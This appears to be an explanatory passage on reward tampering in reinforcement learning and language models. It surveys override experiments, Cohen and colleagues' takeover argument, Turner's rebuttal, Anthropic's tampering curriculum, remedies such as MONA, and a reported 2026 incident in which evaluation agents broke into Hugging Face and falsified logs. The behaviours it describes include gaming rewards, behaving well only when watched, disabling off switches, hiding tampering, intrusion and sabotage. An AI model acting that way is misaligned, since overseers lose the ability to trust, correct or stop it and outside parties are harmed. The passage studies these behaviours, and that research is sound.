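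Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there, $\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, even if something will prevent the agent from taking it. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the value of a sampled next action instead. Langlois and Everitt distinguish Virtual Sarsa, which samples that action from the agent's policy, from Empirical Sarsa, which uses the action that occurs after any override. They also consider evolution strategies, which vary whole policies and favour those that receive the most reward.

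They proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to values that would be correct if there were no overrides. If Empirical Sarsa converges, its values account for later overrides but not for one at the current step. Evolution strategies search for the policy that gets the most reward with the overrides in place. The proofs cover agents that store a separate value for each state-action pair and try every pair infinitely often.

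In one test, the agent chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, with a 10% chance of getting the other one. Completing the task honestly gave a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function raised each reward by 1. Before a real run, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy. If the simulated agent exploited the flaw, the supervisor aborted the run and the agent received −3. For each algorithm, all 100 training runs ended in the same policy. The last column is calculated from these rewards and the 10% chance.

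| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

A consistently honest policy would have earned a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves well only where the supervisor is watching. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because these algorithms make the flaw obvious.

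Ignoring overrides is a drawback in other situations. Langlois and Everitt adapted two environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, one where the agent can disable its off switch and one where it can drink whisky that makes its later actions erratic. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch but avoided the whisky. A designer can get the desired behavior in both environments only by deciding beforehand which interventions the algorithm should treat as overrides and which as ordinary events.

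Everitt and Hutter take these findings as a hint that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some forms of Sarsa TI-considering. That would make one of their designs easier to build, but neither test involved a changing reward function.

### Would a capable agent seek its reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argued that we should expect a sufficiently advanced agent to tamper with its reward. They imagine a box that displays how well the world is going as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses, that it is rewarded for the number on the box or that it is rewarded for the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper marked "1" in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number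 on the paper, and no observation can refute the hypothesis that the reward always depended on the camera's reading.

The argument rests on these assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of learning more.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
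4. An experiment to separate the hypotheses costs it little.
5. Its range of actions is rich enough that some policy would let it take control of its reward.
6. It can probably beat weaker opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

The last assumption matters because people would try to stop the agent. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* compares their chances to those of a person playing Go against AlphaGo. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to compete with people for energy and win, leaving none for growing food. They wrote in The Decoder that deploying such an agent is probably incompatible with human survival.

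Alex Turner objected in 2022 that training on reward need not produce an agent that seeks reward. His argument mainly concerned policy-gradient methods, in which reward adjusts a network so that the computations that led to it become more likely in similar situations. If someone presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, this strengthens the robot's routines for finding and moving rubbish. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no habit of acting to get the button pressed, and pressing it might replace the goals it already has. The theorems that guarantee reward-maximising behaviour assume that the agent tries everything, which no agent in the real world can do. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, because AIXI chooses actions by predicting reward. The writer gwern replied that a broad range of RL algorithms do optimise reward, according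 to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum.

Everitt and his coauthors do not settle this dispute. They define an RL agent as any agent that optimises a reward signal, so their Claim 1, that a standard RL agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper, assumes what Turner doubts. They also say that they deal only with outer alignment (whether the training objective is right), not inner alignment (whether the trained model pursues that objective). If Turner is right, Claim 1 remains true but both it and the remedies apply to fewer systems, since current-RF optimization offers no guarantee about a network that has learned some other goal.

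REALab does not settle the question either. Its standard agent learned to tamper, but it could have done so without any notion of reward. If it bumped into the blocks while exploring and got a high reading, training would have made those movements more frequent. Turner advised keeping the button away from the agent until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. This is hard to do when the agent works right next to its grader.

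Turner has since conceded that he overlooked the text about reward that language models are trained on before RL begins, which could let RL strengthen plans aimed at reward from the start.

### Language models and their graders

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on a curriculum of increasingly serious ways to game a task, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave the models access to the code that computed their reward, a situation the training had not covered. Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, cite the result as 45 cases of reward tampering in 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, including seven in which the model tried to hide what it had done. Retraining the models not to game the early tasks reduced the tampering but did not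 eliminate it. Adding harmlessness training to the curriculum did not prevent it.

Denison and colleagues designed the curriculum to draw this behaviour out, so we can learn little from the rate about ordinary training. More importantly, the models tampered even though training had never rewarded them for tampering with that code. A causal influence diagram can't predict this, because it shows what an agent would gain under a given objective, not how behaviour learned on one task carries over to another.

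Ozer and colleagues also summarise later work. In one study, learning to exploit the rewards of coding tasks coincided with broader misalignment, including attempted sabotage in 12% of trials in a safety-research evaluation. Another study of reward-seeking models found no evidence that they sought reward beyond the current episode. If this is true of such models generally, they are still unlike the agent that Cohen and colleagues describe, which would make great efforts to secure its future reward.

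Researchers often use "reward hacking" both for tampering and for exploiting a badly written test. A model that edits the test is tampering with the reward function, whereas one that writes down the expected answers without solving the general problem leaves the reward process intact. Some cases are harder to classify. In experiments cited by Ozer and colleagues, reasoning models playing chess sometimes modified the environment when they seemed unlikely to win by ordinary play. If a program declares the winner from a stored position, altering that position could count as interfering with the information the reward function receives (RF-input tampering) or as an illegal move in a larger game.

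A security incident in July 2026 shows that the distinction does not depend on how much harm is done. During cybersecurity evaluations run by OpenAI, AI agents reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ozer and colleagues report that about 700 agents took part in the intrusion and used information from outside the evaluation to improve their scores. Obtaining answers this way is closer to exploiting the test than to tampering, since the scoring could still work as written. Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and succeeded in about 7% of attempts. That would be RF-input tampering if the records contributed to the score.

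*MONA*, which uses short-sighted, approval-based training, comes closest to directly testing a remedy on language models. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and was scored on whether the program passed. Ordinary RL led it to write tests that were too easy, while MONA avoided this. In a gridworld experiment on sensor tampering, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An ordinary RL agent learned to block the camera and push in more boxes, but the MONA agent did the task as intended.

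Both experiments support short-sighted approval, which is related to the paper's designs but is not one of them. Neither involved current-RF optimization or decoupled queries. In REALab, short-sighted agents still tampered when they could do it in a single step, and a language model that can run commands may be able to do a lot in one step.

### When the grader is a file

If a model can edit the code that grades it during training, the path from its action through the reward function to its reward is open, as in Claim 1. The developer can close this path by copying the finished work to a clean machine and running the original tests there. The present reward function then scores the later state, much as in current-RF optimization. But a current-RF agent uses that function to plan, whereas the clean machine works only while the model cannot reach it. Everitt and Hutter do not expect isolation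 or encryption to work indefinitely as agents become more capable.

The paper's assumptions about TI-ignoring agents only partly fit this situation, in which a project's test suite serves as the reward function. The reward function is often not private, because engineers and other programs also use the test suite, so changing it affects more than the reward. Rewards are state-based if the tests judge only the program, but not if the score also depends on which tests are present. The assumption that the reward function is uninformative clearly fails, since the tests show what the program should do. This failure need not matter for a TI-ignoring agent. Claim 3 in the 2021 version requires only that the reward function be private and state-based, because the agent plans as though it will never see later reward functions.

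Belief-based rewards, which are meant to prevent RF-input tampering, would be harder to apply because the reward function must take the agent's estimate of the world's state as input, and a language model does not keep that estimate in a form that a grader can look up. Running the original tests on a clean machine does not solve this problem, nor does it fix tests that were badly written from the start.
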